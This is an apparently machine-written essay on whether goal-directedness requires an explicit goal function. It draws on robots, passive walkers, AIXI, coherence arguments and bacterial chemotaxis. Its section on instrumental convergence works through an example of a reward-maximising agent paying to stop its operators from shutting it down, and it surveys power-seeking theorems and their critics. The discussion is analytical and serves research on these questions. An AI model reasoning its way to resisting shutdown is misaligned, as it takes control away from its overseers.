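# Whether goal-directed behaviour needs an explicit goal function or arises from embodiment and situatedness

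## The question and its terms

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that reaches the same end from different starting points and adjusts when something disturbs it. For example, when a cleaning robot's battery runs low, it drives back to its charger from any corner of the room and goes round a chair left in its way. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued for decades about what a system must have inside it to behave like this.

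One tradition, from economics and decision theory, describes an agent as maximising an objective. Its basic tool is the utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A rival tradition in robotics, biology and cognitive science holds that goal-seeking arises from the body's interaction with its surroundings, and that the agent need not store a goal. The dispute matters for AI because many forecasts about advanced systems start from the assumption that those systems will have objectives and pursue them.

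Both traditions can explain the robot. Suppose an engineer opens up three robots that dock equally well in an empty room. The first has a program that holds the charger's coordinates on a map, plans a route there and follows it. The second has a lamp over its charger and no map. Its two light sensors drive its two wheels so that it turns towards the brighter side, and a low battery switches this circuit on. The third cuts its motors when the battery is low and rolls down a sloping floor to the charger.

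### Three things called a goal function

Much of the disagreement comes from using "goal function" to mean three different things. A *selection criterion* is a standard outside the agent that determines which agents or behaviours survive selection. Examples are biological fitness and the reward or training loss used to train a neural network. A *represented goal* is a state inside the agent that stands for an outcome and steers the agent's actions towards it, as the stored coordinates do in the robot with the map. An *ascribed goal* is one an observer attributes to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour well.

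Any of these can occur without the others. Imagine researchers who breed robot controllers, as some have, and keep whichever ones bring the robot back to its charger most often. The selection criterion already applies in the first generation, but the controllers are random and the robots spin on the spot. Nothing inside them stands for the charger, and nobody watching would credit them with a goal. Suppose instead that an engineer writes a single program, tries no alternatives, and gives it the charger's coordinates. If a wheel jams and the robot goes in circles, it still has a represented goal and issues commands to get there, but assuming that it is heading for the charger would not help an observer predict its movements. The robot on the sloping floor has only an ascribed goal. Nobody selected it for docking and nothing in it stands for the charger, but "It goes home when it is tired"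 predicts its movements well.

Goals are therefore easy to ascribe. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score only reflects how well a formal model fits the system. In one of their examples, a mouse wanders through a maze that contains a black hole instead of cheese. Every route ends in the black hole, so random wandering looks exactly like expert pursuit of it. They also raise a problem of granularity. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Similarly, the docking robot's goal might be the charger, the electricity or the light of the lamp. Watching it in its usual room will not show which, but moving the lamp away from the charger would partly settle the question. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion looks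 too strong for systems that an experimenter can alter, but they are right to warn against inferring goals from behaviour alone.

### What counts as goal-directed

The idea of defining purpose by behaviour, in both machines and animals, owes much to the essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms.

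"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behaviour by narrowing the category of behaviour in steps. Behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. It is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, which rules out a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. The object usually reaches that condition through negative feedback, in which the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next, so that its action shrinks the gap. A target-seeking torpedo meets the definition. A clock does not, because its movement is orderly but not directed to a final condition. A gun does not either, because reaching a goal is not part of how it works and people can just as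 well fire it at random.

Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that the definition was vague, and they were inconsistent about feedback. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, but then described a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast to correct on the way, as purposeful behaviour without it. A definition that requires adjustment after a disturbance fits the stricter view, that all purposeful behaviour needs feedback.

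A thermostat and the boiler it controls together meet the definition. Whether the room starts cold or warm, and even if someone opens a window, the boiler runs until the temperature is back at the set point, the value to which a feedback system returns a variable after a disturbance. Tugby (2024) lists thermostats alongside speed governors and heat-seeking missiles as familiar goal-directed devices. The thermostat alone does not meet the definition, because it only switches energy that stays outside it, which the 1943 scheme classes as passive. Whether the behaviour counts as goal-directed therefore depends on what one includes in the system.

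A rock rolling downhill does not qualify, because gravity drives it, no error signal guides it, and it stays put if it lodges behind a tree. A marble in a bowl is a harder case, because it settles at the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a push. The energy condition excludes it, as does a strict reading of "adjusts" that requires the system to change its own activity to make up for the disturbance. The philosopher Ernest Nagel added a further requirement to exclude such cases. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, doubts that any purely behavioural definition can do everything its supporters want: exclude the marble, pick out a single goal, and explain how a salmon can be heading for a home stream that has dried up. The salmon is especially hard for a theory based on feedback to explain, because a stream that no longer exists sends no signals.

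Okasha also distinguishes three contexts in which biologists speak of goals. When they discuss organisms and their parts in general, they mean processes that reach an endpoint despite disturbances, such as a salmon's homing or the regulation of water in the blood. This is goal-directed behaviour in the sense above. When they study animal minds, they mean, more strictly, behaviour that stems from a mental representation of the outcome. An insect flying towards a light has a goal in the first sense but not the second. When they explain why a trait evolved, they often treat the organism as if it were an agent pursuing fitness. They might say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they "want" the colony to raise the queen's offspring instead. The bees don't have this desire, and biologists who speak this way are restating a selection criterion as a goal.

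An animal's behaviour can be goal-directed in one of these senses but not in another. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day in response to light, but natural selection probably favoured the habit for a benefit correlated with light intensity, such as avoiding predators. Portia spiders make long detours round obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments that Okasha cites found that they follow a rule of thumb, choosing their direction at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in their field of view. The detour is still goal-directed, but it is a mistake to infer a plan from it, even though the spiders appear to survey the ground first.

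Okasha concludes that goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world only if the processes people call goal-directed share some inner mechanism. He thinks the best candidate is an inner representation of the goal state that helps cause the process, and he does not require that representation to be conscious.

### When a goal is explicit

A goal is explicit when an identifiable part of the agent encodes it and changing that part redirects the agent's behaviour. If the robot with the map had the kitchen door's coordinates in place of the charger's, the same planner and wheels would take it to the door. Similarly, turning a thermostat's dial from 18 to 22 degrees changes the temperature it maintains, so by this standard the thermostat has an explicit goal, though a very simple one. The standard separates explicitness from intelligence and consciousness, though it may seem generous.

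Both halves of the definition are necessary. Replacing the lamp-following robot's light sensors with microphones will make it head for a loudspeaker. The light sensors therefore steer its behaviour, but they register only the current brightness at the robot's position and don't encode an outcome. Conversely, a memory entry that reads "charger" but feeds into no other component encodes something without steering behaviour.

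The natural way to check is an *intervention test*, which changes the supposed goal, or the value of its outcome, to see whether behaviour changes accordingly. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such tests to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that researchers have no established method for attributing goals to AI systems. Their own evaluation covers a model's internal states as well as its behaviour.

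Sometimes a goal is explicit in a robot's design but not in the running machine. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991), in *New Approaches to Robotics*, describes Flakey, a robot whose programmers wrote down the goals it should satisfy. Software then translated their program into a network of logic gates and delay elements. An observer can still legitimately speak of the robot's goals, but the running robot manipulates no symbols that stand for them.

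The human brain is a harder case still, because it is unclear what, if anything, it represents explicitly. A woman walking home from work has a goal if anything does, but nobody can identify the cells that encode "home" and change them so that she walks to the station instead. The encoding may be spread over many cells that also have other functions. Failing to find an explicit goal is therefore weak evidence that no goal is represented, particularly in a system that investigators have few tools to read.

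### Body and surroundings

People often confuse embodiment with situatedness. *Embodiment* means having a body whose shape, materials, sensors and needs help to produce behaviour. *Situatedness* means acting in continuous exchange with an environment that the agent senses and changes. Brooks illustrated the difference with two machines of his day. An airline reservation system is situated, since it answers thousands of requests a second and its answers vary as its database changes, but it has no body. An industrial spray-painting robot has a body and must correct for gravity, but it runs through a fixed series of movements without perceiving the object it paints. Bodies also differ in how much of an agent's behaviour they explain. The paint robot's arm carries out the behaviour but does little to generate it. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed studying complete software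 agents in operating systems and databases, which it treated as real environments.

Walking machines without controllers are the clearest examples of behaviour produced by the body itself. McGeer (1990), in *Passive Dynamic Walking*, analysed and built a biped that is little more than two stiff legs with curved feet, hinged at the hip. The standing leg tips forward over its foot like an upside-down pendulum while the free leg swings through like an ordinary one and lands in time to catch the fall, and then the legs swap roles. The machine loses some energy at each footfall and regains it by walking down a gentle slope. Small motors lifted the test machine's feet clear of the ground, but gravity and inertia alone generated the gait. On a slope of 2.5% it walked at 0.46 metres per second.

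The gait is also stable. McGeer treated each step as a function of the step before, so that a small error *e* in the walking pattern grows or shrinks by a constant factor:

*e* (next step) = *z* × *e* (this step)

If *z* lies between −1 and 1, the error dies out. For the test machine, McGeer calculated a *z* of 0.70 for errors in speed, which leaves about a sixth of the error after five steps. A mismatch between speed and step length had a *z* of −0.83, so it reverses direction at every step and fades more slowly. The recovery has limits, and the machine falls over if someone stands it upright and lets go. In his calculations, a typical walker could recover from a shove up to about a quarter as strong as the one needed to topple a similar machine standing with its legs locked. Harder jostling required active control.

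*A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes a walker without the extra legs that had kept earlier machines from falling sideways. It has knees, specially shaped feet and swinging arms, and it walks down a 3.1-degree slope at 0.51 metres per second, using about 1.3 watts. Scaled to the weight of Honda's 130-kilogram P3 humanoid, it would use about 34 watts, whereas the P3 used roughly 2,000 while controlling its joint angles. On a good day, when a practised person launched it, the walker settled into a steady gait about 80% of the time. But it didn't hold its heading well, and it walked the length of a five-metre ramp without going off the side in only about 15% of launches.

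The stability of McGeer's machine is not enough to show that it has the goal of walking. It returns to the same gait after small disturbances, much as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. But on a different slope it settles into a different gait and does nothing to restore the old one, whereas a thermostat in colder weather runs the boiler longer to hold the same temperature. The walker spends no energy of its own to close a gap between how things are and some end. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, also take the possibility of success and failure to be characteristic of intentional behaviour. When the walker strays off the ramp, it fails only by the experimenters' standard, because nothing in the machine registers an error.

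Proponents of the embodied view can use the walkers to show how little control a complicated movement needs. They still have to explain what a system needs beyond stability for its behaviour to have a goal. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes robots that walk on level ground using small power sources instead of a slope, but powering a gait does not give it a destination.

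### Four questions for every case

Bacteria, infants, rats and language models differ too much for a single test, but the same questions apply to all of them:

1. What shaped the behaviour? The answer may be a designer, natural selection, a reward or the agent's own experience. It explains why the behaviour exists, and leaves open what is inside the agent.
2. What does the agent represent? It may hold a state that stands for the outcome, or only respond to whatever its sensors register now.
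3. What do the body and surroundings contribute? For two of the docking robots, a lamp or a sloping floor does work that a map and a planner do in the other.
4. What happens when conditions change? Rival explanations that agree about ordinary days often disagree here.

Suppose someone moves the charger and its lamp across the room overnight. The robot with the map drives to an empty patch of floor, the lamp-follower finds the charger in its new place, and the third robot rolls to the bottom of the slope as before. So the robot with the explicit goal does no better than the one that rolls, and worse than the lamp-follower. But it is the only one that someone can redirect to the kitchen door by changing an entry in its memory.

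## AIXI: an ideal agent defined by its objective

Unlike the passive walkers, which have bodies but no objective, AIXI is a purely mathematical agent with an objective and no body. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a formal model of the most intelligent agent possible, one with unlimited computing power and no prior knowledge of the world it acts in. Nobody can build it, but it is the most exact statement of the view that an agent is something that maximises an objective. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) justified this starting point by claiming that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence can be described as maximising some utility function.

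### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, AIXI acts, and its environment then returns an observation and a numerical reward. An action might be the movement of a limb, and an observation might be a camera image. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In a chess example from *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. AIXI's task is to collect as much total reward as it can before a fixed last cycle.

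If the agent knew exactly how its environment worked, it could list every possible sequence of actions, work out the rewards each would bring and pick the best. AIXI doesn't know, so it treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the environment. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI eliminates a program as soon as its outputs differ from what the agent has received.

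At any moment, countless programs pass this test, and their predictions differ. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. Ray Solomonoff devised this weighting in the 1960s for predicting sequences. It turns the old advice to prefer simple explanations into a numerical rule, while keeping every explanation that fits the facts.

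Hutter's simplest version of AIXI fits on one line. The round brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what varies:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers only those programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The symbols mean the following:

- k is the current cycle and m is the last one.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle k.
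- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is what it prints when it runs q on the agent's actions from the first cycle to the last.
- Σ adds up a quantity over all the possibilities in the brackets.
- max is the highest value the agent can reach by varying an action, and arg max is the action that reaches it.

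The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum gives the plausibility of each possible complete history, which is the total weight of the programs that would produce it. The square brackets contain the reward still to come. The alternating max and Σ then work back from the last cycle to the present. The sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima reflect the assumption that the agent will choose its later actions in the same way.

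Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and can press a left or a right button, and pretend that only two programs still fit everything it has seen. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. The other is 12 bits long and gives 0 for left and 3 for right. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer, so their shares are 80% and 20%. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so AIXI presses left. If the longer program gave 5 for right, the expected reward for right would be 1, and AIXI would press right. In an earlier cycle, either press would also reveal which program was correct, and the formula would count the value of knowing this.

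AIXI has a goal in the strictest sense, because the calculation that selects its actions includes the total of future rewards. But the formula contains no reference to chess, chargers or anything else in the world. If someone reversed the signs of the chess rewards, the same formula would produce an agent that learned to lose at chess.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent collects more reward on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Other agents can still beat it in particular environments. For example, an agent that always presses right will collect more reward wherever pressing right is rewarded from the start. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the top score by definition. The measure assumes that simple environments matter most, and it judges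 simplicity by program length, which depends on the choice of universal machine.

### Whether competence requires maximising

AIXI maximises because Hutter defined it that way, which settles nothing about agents that engineers train or that evolve. To apply conclusions about the ideal to real agents, one needs a reason to think that any sufficiently competent agent will resemble it. The usual reason is known as the coherence argument:

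1. An agent whose preferences break certain axioms is open to exploitation.
2. Highly capable agents avoid exploitation.
3. Therefore highly capable agents maximise expected utility.

Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences obey their axioms exactly when one can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Roughly, the other two axioms require that a small enough change in a gamble's odds does not reverse a preference, and that adding the same third possibility to two options does not change their order.

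The first premise is most convincing for transitivity. Suppose an agent holds C and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It will pay a trader a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A and a third to swap A for C. It then holds C again but has three fewer pennies, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Completeness is harder to defend. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences a utility function can represent, not about exploitation. The link to exploitation comes from separate arguments, like the one about pennies, which rest on further assumptions. Imagine a traveller who has no preference between a mountain holiday and a beach holiday but isn't indifferent either, since a £50 discount on one wouldn't make her prefer it. If she swaps the mountain holiday for the beach holiday,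 then swaps back to the same mountain holiday at £50 more, she has lost £50 for nothing. Thornley points out that if she never chooses an option worse than one she has already turned down, she can keep her incomplete preferences without being exploited.

Some of his critics reply that an agent that follows this rule will come to look as if its preferences were complete, because each past choice restricts later ones. Others object to his definition of a coherence theorem. They count any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating choice to some kind of consistency, and many such results exist. The first reply is more interesting, but it involves a large concession. On this account, the complete preferences summarize the agent's past choices, so they are at most an ascribed goal.

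The second premise is weaker than it looks, because somebody has to offer the losing trades, and working out a fully consistent set of preferences may take more effort than the occasional lost penny is worth. One can instead claim that training or competition weeds out agents that suffer sure losses. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions this version of the premise and is sceptical of it. Even if it holds, selection removes only the inconsistencies that cause losses in situations the agents actually meet.

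Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that maximising a utility function does not imply having goals. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to the exact history that occurred and 0 to every other. A robot that twitches at random maximises the function that rewards those twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* follows Shah in concluding that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness, since it rules out no behaviour and some behaviour has no goal.

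*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One natural repair is to let utility depend only on certain outcomes, such as the number of parcels delivered, rather than the whole history. The twitching robot then no longer qualifies. But this restriction adds an assumption about what the agent cares about that the axioms don't provide. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, but for a more modest conclusion than the original. A force can push agents towards consistency without making them fully consistent, and most people are capable and somewhat inconsistent.

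### Why a maximiser would resist shutdown

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that if an agent maximises the total of some quantity, one can predict part of its behaviour without knowing what the quantity is.

Suppose an agent earns 10 units a day for ten days, but its operators plan to switch it off after day two. It can give up 5 units to prevent this. If it does nothing, it earns 2 × 10 = 20 units. If it prevents the shutdown, it earns 10 × 10 − 5 = 95, so a maximiser will prevent it. It would give up as many as 80 units to guarantee that it stays on, and it would give up 5 for an attempt with a better than one-in-sixteen chance of success.

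The units could be paperclips, translated pages or treated patients. Shutdown matters to the agent only because it would lose eight days of output, so the agent needs no fear of death or instinct to survive.

This result depends on how much the agent values those eight days. An agent whose objective covers only the first two days gets 20 units if it accepts shutdown and 15 if it interferes, so it lets the operators switch it off. An agent that values each day half as much as the day before also accepts shutdown if the 5-unit loss from interfering falls on day one, because the eight extra days are then worth only 4.98 units to it. Operators could also change the outcome by crediting the agent with more than 75 units for accepting shutdown. An agent that doesn't know about the switch, or can't interfere with it, won't resist shutdown whatever its objective is.

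*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final goals call for the same means. Besides survival, Tarsney lists resources, information, cognitive improvement and the preservation of one's present goals among the proposed means. Preserving goals follows the same pattern as the shutdown example, since an agent that wants many paperclips can expect fewer if someone changes it to want few.

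Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue something that would help with its goals, because it can have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The ten-day agent has only one goal, so it has nothing to weigh against its extra 75 units. Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Whether trained language models resist shutdown is a separate, empirical question.

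### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) try to define "a wide range of goals" precisely enough for a proof. They use finite Markov decision processes, which have a fixed set of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a reward for each state. The agent can see which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that no other rule beats.

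To count goals, they take an assignment of rewards to states and shuffle it in every possible way. Suppose an agent can enter either a shutdown state, where it stays for ever, or a room with two states, where it can settle in either. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be distributed over the three states in six ways, and in the long run the agent does best by settling wherever the 3 is. The 3 falls on the shutdown state in two of the six cases and inside the room in four, so avoiding shutdown is optimal under most of these reward functions. With a hundred states in the room instead of two, the share rises from two thirds to 100 out of 101.

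The general theorems extend this reasoning. Suppose the options that one action opens up include a relabelled copy of those that another opens up, and the two sets are suitably separate. Then at least as many shuffles favour the first action. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best average reward the agent can obtain from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The two-state room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The theorems also cover a version of Pac-Man in which the states can carry any rewards. Most assignments of rewards look nothing like the game's real scoring, but most still make it optimal to avoid immediate death, because a dead player can reach only one state.

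Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the full state, and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their theorems also describe agents that maximise the reward itself, as AIXI does, whereas a system trained with rewards may end up pursuing something else.

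Thorstad's best objection is that the number of shuffled reward functions that favour resisting shutdown is not the probability that training will produce one of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most shuffles favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They grant that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find rewards without bad incentives. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* instead considers which policies would be best for most goals that have a compact description. That excludes many arbitrary shuffles, but it still leaves open which goals training favours.

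Thorstad also imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Once Dreamland has enough states, the counting argument implies that most agents will go there and count sheep. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value these states similarly because they are so alike. But then the number of available states no longer predicts what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that prediction.

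Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also supposes that an agent's desires are random. He finds that instrumental rationality then favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and offer more choices later, but he finds no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the preservation of desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

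Tarsney is more sympathetic. He drops the assumption that agents collect rewards state by state and considers any agent that maximises expected utility over final outcomes. On his simplest definition, an agent gains power if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, and some others. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely than not to choose more power. Survival usually counts as power in this sense, since a living agent can generally get what it would have got by dying if it does nothing.

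But Tarsney also proves that no such ranking can cover all cases. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise any one of them to a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the rest. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to each of the others expects 1 from the first option and 4/5 from the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to each of the others expects 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second, so it prefers the second. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

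Tarsney expects convergence to be most predictive for agents that have a real chance of near-absolute power, since almost any maximiser would want it. Convergence may predict little when there are many strong rivals and seeking power is risky and demanding. He does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random, and his view on this is close to Thorstad's.

### An agent outside its world

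No computer can run AIXI. Applying the formula requires knowing which programs print a given history, but some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on AIXI's action, but there is in general no way to tell when they have settled. Hutter therefore designed a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which is at least as good as any agent limited to programs of length *l* and computing time *t*. Its own computing time grows as *t* × 2^*l*. For programs of 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, the factor 2^*l* is about 10^30. Cruder approximations have run on real machines, and one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error.

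AIXI's other problem is that it is separate from its environment, and more computing power would not solve this. Hutter models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines that share a pair of tapes. The agent writes its actions on one, and the environment writes observations and rewards on the other. Each machine has a private work tape that the other cannot reach, so nothing in the environment can alter how the agent calculates. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating him.

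Suppose that an approximation of AIXI controls a robot, and that an anvil hangs over the computer that runs it. AIXI can represent a future in which the anvil falls and every later observation is blank and every reward zero, because some program prints that sequence. It cannot represent the anvil stopping the calculation, because in the formula the same maximisation keeps choosing actions, and every program keeps receiving them, until cycle m. Some versions of the mathematics let the exchange end early, but the ending is then part of the environment's output, not damage to the agent. AIXI also cannot represent how its own calculation would change if the anvil only dented the computer and corrupted its memory, or if an engineer replaced the processor with a faster one.

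This makes self-preservation harder to derive. The ten-day agent resists shutdown because it predicts that shutdown would end its reward. AIXI could not learn by trying that a falling anvil is followed by zero reward, so it would have to infer this from other evidence.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the wider problem "embedded agency". An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, with no sharp boundary between it and its surroundings. It is made of the same kind of matter as everything else, so the world can damage or rewrite it. It is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it, let alone of every possible world. It may also have to reason about itself or about a successor it is building. Being embedded is different from being embodied. A program in a data centre is embedded, because its processor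 can overheat, even if its hardware does little to shape its behaviour. AIXI is situated but neither embodied nor embedded.

AIXI also cannot correctly model a second AIXI in its environment. Its hypotheses cover a very broad class of environments, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than anything in that class. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, an environment that contains a second AIXI therefore falls outside the hypotheses of the first.

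Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct repair, joint AIXI, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. For certain sequences of actions, joint AIXI fails to learn even an environment that only returns the agent's last action as its reward. But Wyeth and Hutter chose those sequences to be as difficult as possible, and joint AIXI might never produce them. A small mathematical correction also lets the agent learn any deterministic environment. They prefer reflective AIXI, which gives the agent and the environments it considers access to the same special source of answers, so that the agent can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, which no embedded agent has.

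Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain and rewards that depended partly on its battery level. Since the robot would start with essentially no knowledge of the world, he thought it would need a teacher at first to keep it from running out of battery. He left open whether it could learn to preserve itself or would need part of that tendency from the start.

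## How E. coli finds food without representing it

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, finds food by drifting towards higher concentrations of certain sugars and amino acids, a behaviour called chemotaxis. Cells that start in different places gather where the concentration is highest, and a cell that is knocked off course soon drifts towards higher concentrations again. The behaviour is therefore goal-directed, and natural selection shaped it. Biologists know most of the molecules involved, so they can check whether any part of the mechanism represents food.

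### Runs and tumbles

The cell swims by rotating roughly six helical filaments, or flagella, each with a motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curved path called a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a new direction. Berg (1988) puts the average run at about 1 second and the average tumble at about 0.1 second in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*. He and Douglas Brown tracked single cells under a microscope in 1972. One cell, whose path Lecuit reproduces in *Cellular Motility*, made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at an average speed of 21.2 micrometres a second.

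The cell can only change how long it keeps swimming in one direction, so it cannot steer towards anything. Runs that happen to lead up a gradient last longer than usual, and runs that lead down it last about as long as usual.

E. coli is so small that collisions with water molecules turn it by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds, so it cannot hold a course. It also cannot find its way by comparing the concentrations at its front and back, because a swimming cell always meets more molecules in front, and every direction would seem to lead up the gradient. Instead, it compares concentrations over time as it swims, so its movement turns a difference in space into a change over time. If the concentration rises by 10% per millimetre, a cell swimming straight up the gradient at 20 micrometres a second encounters a rise of about 0.2% each second.

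A simplified example shows how this produces progress. Suppose a cell can swim only up or down a gradient, at 20 micrometres a second, and that each 0.1-second tumble leaves it equally likely to go either way. Runs up last 1.5 seconds and runs down last 1 second. One run each way, with two tumbles, takes 2.7 seconds and moves the cell 30 micrometres up and 20 down. The cell therefore gains 10 micrometres, or about 3.7 micrometres a second. It makes this progress even though half its runs go the wrong way and nothing in it represents where the food is.

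Real cells climb more slowly than those in the example, since most of their runs lie at an angle to the gradient. When Berg simulated 100 cells for ten minutes each, they drifted upwards at 1.7 micrometres a second, about 8% of their swimming speed. Real tumbles also turn the cell less than those in the example. The average turn is 58 degrees, according to *Changes in direction from run to run* in BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, whereas random turns would average 90.

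### A memory made of methyl groups

Receptors in the cell's membrane bind the attractant outside and control an enzyme inside, CheA. Active CheA passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, which diffuses to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the run tends to continue. The signal changes only how likely a tumble is at any moment.

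With these parts alone, the cell would tumble less wherever attractant was plentiful, whether or not the concentration was rising. A slower reaction lets it compare the present concentration with the past one. The enzyme CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Methyl groups make the receptors more active, which offsets the effect of the attractant. Because they take seconds to build up, their number reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, while the attractant bound to the receptors reflects the concentration now.

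Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back this memory goes. They fixed cells to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor spun the whole cell, and released brief pulses of attractant from a fine pipette. After a pulse, the cells turned counterclockwise more than usual for about a second and then less than usual for about three. A cell therefore responds to the difference between the average concentration over the last second and that over the three seconds before. This difference is zero at any steady concentration and two units if the concentration has been rising by one unit a second. Mutants without working CheR and CheB respond to the last second much as normal cells do, but they do not compare it with the three seconds before.

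The response is very sensitive. Berg estimated that when one extra aspartate molecule binds to one of a cell's roughly 600 aspartate receptors, the fraction of time that a motor turns counterclockwise briefly rises by about 0.1.

### What the cell responds to

Two older experiments serve as intervention tests. In 1969 Julius Adler placed a thin tube of attractant in a suspension of bacteria for an hour and counted the cells that swam in. Mutants that lacked the enzymes to use the sugar galactose as food still swam to it in large numbers. Normal cells ignored glycerol, on which they grow well. They swam strongly towards the amino acid serine but ignored pyruvate, even though they convert serine into pyruvate and readily use pyruvate. The cells swim towards particular molecules regardless of how useful those molecules are to them.

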